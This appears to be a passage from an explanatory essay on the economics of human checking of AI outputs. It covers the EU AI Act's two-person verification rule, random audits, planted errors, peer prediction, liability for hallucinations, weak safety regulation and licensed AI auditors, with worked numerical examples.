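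European Union law requires double-checking for one use of AI, remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces a passage from the law's preamble that allows the two to work for different organisations and one of them to be the person operating the system. The rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers two checks disproportionate. This exception covers some of the uses in which a false match could do the most harm, for example by leading to a wrongful arrest.

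The two-person rule is law but doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment moved the starting date from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision as reasons. It left the rule unchanged. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new date is fixed even if the standards are late again. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

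Two checkers can still free-ride under this rule, because either can confirm a match without looking at it properly. If they slack off no more than the pairs in Cymek's 2018 experiments did, two people will probably still catch slightly more false matches than one. The rule also leads to more correct matches being rejected. If each person wrongly rejects 5% of them, two people reject nearly 10%.

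When two people check the same match, it matters most that they work separately, because a second person who sees the first one's approval has less reason to check. An organisation could record each person's verdict before showing it to the other. It could also tell each person later which false matches they let through, since individual feedback reduced loafing in Cymek's experiments.

### Random audits

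Someone named as the checker may still stop looking if they hardly ever find an error. An employer can audit a random sample of the work and fine checkers for errors they missed. As in the inspection game, bigger fines work better if the employer commits to an audit rate and keeps paying for audits even when they find nothing.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study this kind of commitment, with benefit claims as one example. Suppose a truthful claim pays $1,000, an inflated one pays $2,000, and a cheat who is audited loses $4,000. If the agency audits 25% of the larger claims, cheating and honesty pay the same on average. Das and colleagues assume that claimants then settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the agency, so it has to audit slightly more than 25%. They prove that in their model a larger penalty or a cheaper audit never leaves the agency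 worse off.

Auditing people who check AI outputs is harder, because re-examining an output reveals a skipped check only if the output is wrong. Suppose 1% of outputs are wrong and the employer re-examines 10% of them. The employer then catches one in a thousand skipped checks, so the fine has to exceed $5,000 to deter someone who would save $5 by skipping a check. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the fine has to exceed $50,000, which few employees could pay.

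### Contracts with random inspection

Customers have a similar problem with AI providers, who can secretly run a cheaper model than the one they promised. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies contracts in which the customer sees a rough sign of quality and can pay for a closer inspection.

Suppose good work is worth $6 to the customer and costs the provider $1, bad work is worthless and costs nothing, and the customer can tell them apart only through a $4 inspection. A customer who inspects every job and pays $1 for good work comes out $1 ahead. If good work were worth only $5, the inspections would use up the whole gain.

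Random inspection seems to solve this with very little inspection. The customer could inspect 10% of jobs and pay $10 whenever an inspection finds good work. The provider still receives $1 on average, and the customer keeps $4.60. Inspecting 1% of jobs and paying $100 leaves the customer $4.96. Saig and colleagues prove that in general there may be no best contract, because the customer can always gain a little more by inspecting less often and promising a larger payment. They consider this unrealistic, since it would let customers inspect for almost nothing.

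A best contract provably exists again if the customer can't commit to an inspection rate, or if an inspection can lower the payment but never raise it. In the example, a customer bound by the second restriction does best by paying $2 per job, inspecting half the jobs and paying nothing when an inspection finds bad work. The provider would save $1 by cheating but lose $2 half the time, so on average it gains nothing. The customer keeps $2, twice as much as with constant inspection.

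Saig and colleagues also prove that under either restriction, random inspection never leaves the customer worse off than a fixed rule about when to inspect. In their experiments with question-answering and coding data, contracts with selective inspection did better than those that didn't adapt. However, a customer needs enough bargaining power to get such a contract, and an individual chatbot subscriber has none.

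### Planting errors for checkers to find

An employer can keep checks worthwhile by adding errors on purpose. Suppose a check costs $5 and always finds an error, and the employer pays $100 for each planted error that a checker reports. If real errors are too rare to matter to the checker, checking pays when

share of outputs with a planted error × $100 > $5,

or when the employer plants errors in more than 5% of outputs. At 6%, a checker earns $6 per output on average and keeps $1 after the cost of the check. If checks found only 80% of planted errors, the share would have to exceed 6.25%.

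Planting errors avoids the verifier's dilemma because checkers always have something to find. TrueBit, a system for outsourcing computations through a blockchain, uses this method. *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) confirms that it works well against lazy checkers as long as the expected reward covers the cost of checking.

It also needs a penalty for false alarms, because otherwise a checker could report an error in every output and collect an average of $6 per output without checking any of them. In a forerunner of TrueBit, Jain and colleagues had participants put down a deposit that they would lose by submitting a false answer or challenging a correct one. In the example, a charge of $6 per false alarm reduces the gain from reporting everything to 36 cents per output, less than the $1 from honest checking.

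Planted errors also reduce free-riding if every checker can earn the reward. If two people check the same output and the employer pays only the first to report a planted error, each can expect to earn an average of $50 per planted error, so the employer has to plant errors in more than 10% of outputs to keep both checking.

Planting errors can backfire. A planted error that checkers miss does real damage unless the employer removes it afterwards. Checkers may learn to recognise planted errors and stop looking for other kinds. The employer can also end up paying for checks that aren't worth doing. If a thousand outputs contain one real error that would do $1,000 of damage, and checking them all takes $5,000 of effort, the group would be better off with no checks.

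Most of the evidence that planting errors would make people check AI outputs more carefully is mathematical. Researchers planted errors in the nursing trial and in the test of Claude Code's approval prompts, but to measure checking rather than to reward it.

### Paying checkers by comparing their reports

Planting errors requires a trusted person who knows where the errors are and can judge the reports. A blockchain may have no such person, and judging a report can take as much work as the original check. *Peer prediction* pays checkers based on how their reports compare with one another's.

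Paying checkers just for agreeing doesn't work when errors are rare, because two checkers can agree by always reporting no error. *It Takes Two* therefore combines peer prediction with planted items and works out payments that make honest checking the best choice. As a simplified example, suppose 10% of outputs contain a planted error, and a perfect check costs $5. Each of two checkers earns $1 if both report no error, earns $50 if both report an error, and loses $10 if they disagree. The table gives one checker's average payoff per output.

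| What the checker does | If the other checks honestly | If the other always reports no error |
|---|---|---|
| Checks and reports honestly | $0.90 | −$5.10 |
| Always reports no error | −$0.10 | $1.00 |
| Always reports an error | −$4.00 | −$10.00 |

A checker whose partner is honest does best by being honest too. But if neither checks, neither has a reason to start, and each earns 10 cents more than if both were honest. Zhao and colleagues prove their main guarantees assuming the other checkers are honest. They also extend the method to withstand some collusion and malicious reports. They calculate payments for verifying AI training but don't test the method on people.

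Peer prediction suits strangers better than colleagues, because colleagues could easily agree to skip the checks. It also can't correct an error that looks right to everyone.

### Who should pay for a missed error

Liability addresses the gap between private and social losses by making someone pay for harm to others. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) compares rules for who should pay. In its model, an expert asks an AI system whether a risky option is safe, as a doctor might ask about surgery. The AI firm can invest in accuracy, but customers can't see how much it invests. If the AI recommends the risky option, the expert can check for a hallucination before going ahead.

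If the expert is liable, they take the patient's whole loss into account and check the AI's advice exactly when doing so is best for everyone. But the AI firm invests nothing in accuracy, because it doesn't pay for errors and can't charge more for accuracy that customers can't see. If the AI firm is liable for advice that the expert followed, it does invest, but the expert usually checks too little unless a bad outcome would seriously damage their reputation.

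De Chiara and colleagues give a numerical example in which the risky option is worth 4 to the expert and is harmful 30% of the time. Harm means a loss of 20 for the patient and a reputational loss of 4 for the expert. A check costs 0.2 and exposes 80% of hallucinations. Hallucinated advice is right by luck half the time.

With these numbers, a liable expert checks when between 14% and 89% of the AI's answers are free of hallucinations. Below that range the expert avoids the risky option, and above it the expert follows the AI without checking. An expert who isn't liable never checks. The last column of the table combines the payoffs of the expert, the AI firm and the patient.

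| Sound answers before any investment | Who is liable | Does the expert check? | Sound answers after investment | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Expert | Yes | 50% | 1.12 |
| 50% | AI firm | No | 63% | 0.99 |
| 80% | Expert | Yes | 80% | 2.04 |
| 80% | AI firm | No | 89% | 2.19 |

The better rule thus changes as AI improves. In this example, making the AI firm liable becomes better once about 65% of answers are sound without further investment, even though it ends checking.

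A combined rule would make the AI firm liable only if the expert has checked. De Chiara and colleagues find that this leads to too much checking, some of it worthless. If a court can confirm that the expert ran a check but not what it found, the expert in the example checks whenever fewer than about 95% of answers are sound. The expert then takes the risky option whatever the result, so the check makes the AI firm pay for the harm but does not prevent any of it.

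Making experts better at finding hallucinations can also backfire, because the AI firm then expects to pay for fewer of them and may invest too little in accuracy. If customers could see how accurate the system was, making the expert liable would produce both the right amount of checking and the right investment. Publishing reliable accuracy tests might therefore do as much good as changing who is liable.

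The model assumes that whoever is liable can pay in full, and that a court can trace the harm to the AI's advice. Nobody has tested its predictions on real cases. Courts already make lawyers pay for invented citations, but the known cases don't show whether this deters anyone.

### Rules that let someone else do less

A regulator can also require a minimum level of safety before any harm occurs. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) prove that a weak requirement can be worse than none in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, since published in PNAS. In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system and makes it safe to some degree. A specialist, such as a company that turns the system into a medical chatbot, can then make it safer. Safer products earn more, and the two firms share the revenue.

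Suppose each unit of safety brings in 1 unit of revenue, which a developer and a specialist split equally, and adding *x* units of safety costs either firm *x*². Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.50. Now suppose a law requires specialists to sell products with a safety of at least 0.40, which is below the current level. The developer can then add nothing and leave the specialist to provide all 0.40. The developer loses 0.05 in revenue but saves 0.0625 in costs, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40.

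| Minimum for the specialist | Minimum for the developer | Safety of the product | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.30 | None | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 | None | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 | None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

In this example, a minimum of 0.30 changes nothing, because the developer would lose too much revenue by letting safety fall that far. Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 that applies only to the specialist makes the product less safe, because the developer leaves the safety work to the specialist, as the analyst leaves the checking to a manager.

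Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule backfires whenever both firms receive part of the revenue, revenue is proportional to safety, and costs rise with the square of the safety added. A minimum can't backfire if it is at or above the level of safety that would exist without regulation. The range of harmful minimums is wider when the developer receives a larger share of the revenue. In a numerical example with three specialists, where the firms also invested in performance, a rule that applied only to the specialists made two of the three products less safe.

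Adding a very weak rule for the developer may not help. If the developer must add at least 0.10 and the specialist must reach 0.40, safety still falls to 0.40. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* accordingly warns, in a later version of its abstract, about weak rules that fall "predominantly" on specialists.

Strong enough safety rules for both firms can benefit everyone, as the last row of the table shows. Both firms would gain if each added more safety, but the specialist moves last and would do better by breaking a promise to add more. The law makes that promise binding, which may be one reason some AI companies ask for regulation.

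These results depend on customers paying more for safety. If they paid nothing for it, unregulated firms in this model would add none, so a weak rule couldn't reduce it. The model also assumes that a regulator can measure safety and that firms always comply. It covers safety in general, but a weak rule could reduce checking in the same way. For example, a law that made hospitals verify AI diagnoses to a low standard might lead developers to test less.

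### Outside auditors and what their certificates do

Somebody has to measure safety before a regulator can require it, and some proposals would have private companies do the measuring. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* describes two similar proposals, one by Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom and the other by Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic. The government would set safety standards and license independent verifiers. AI developers could choose to have a verifier certify them in return for some protection from liability.

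Scholl, a policy analyst, objects that developers would pick the most lenient verifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to assess packages of loans and switched to a competitor if an agency refused to give the top rating, so the ratings stopped reflecting the risks. Buyers of AI might not object to lenient verifiers either, because they bear only part of the harm.

Users could also respond to a certificate by checking less, which can leave the group worse off even if the system has improved. A lenient verifier can make the loss larger. In the first example, where a check costs $5, each output costs the group $15 on average when the error rate is 5% and the user checks. If the verifier wrongly certifies the rate as 2%, the user stops checking and the average cost rises to $50.

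Supporters of licensed verifiers answer the charge of leniency by saying that the government would judge verifiers by results, and that those that failed to ensure the standards were met could lose their licences. In Hadfield and Clark's version, verifiers could also penalise a developer without having to drop it as a client. Freedman argues that independent verifiers would help keep factual questions about safety separate from political decisions.

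How well the threat works depends on how likely a verifier is to lose its licence. If passing an unsafe system keeps a client worth $1 million, and the licence is worth $20 million, the threat deters leniency only when the chance of losing the licence is above 5%. Scholl doubts that governments would carry out the threat. The accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of only $745,000, and governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. Damage to a firm's reputation is sometimes a larger penalty. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, lost its customers after Enron's fraud came to light.

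The promised protection from liability could make matters worse. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, the AI firm invests in accuracy only because it expects to pay for the harm that errors cause. A certificate that reduces those payments also reduces the firm's reason to fix anything the verifier doesn't test.

A regulator could stop developers from shopping around by assigning verifiers at random. Scholl notes that this was part of the solution discussed for rating agencies, but that it would remove the competition meant to make verifiers improve their tests. Alternatively, the regulator could let developers choose their verifiers and re-test a random sample of certified systems. If it re-tested 10% of them, detected 60% of the unsafe systems in that sample and always withdrew the licence of the verifier responsible, a lenient verifier would face a 6% chance of losing its licence for each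 unsafe system it passed, which would be just enough to deter it in the example above.
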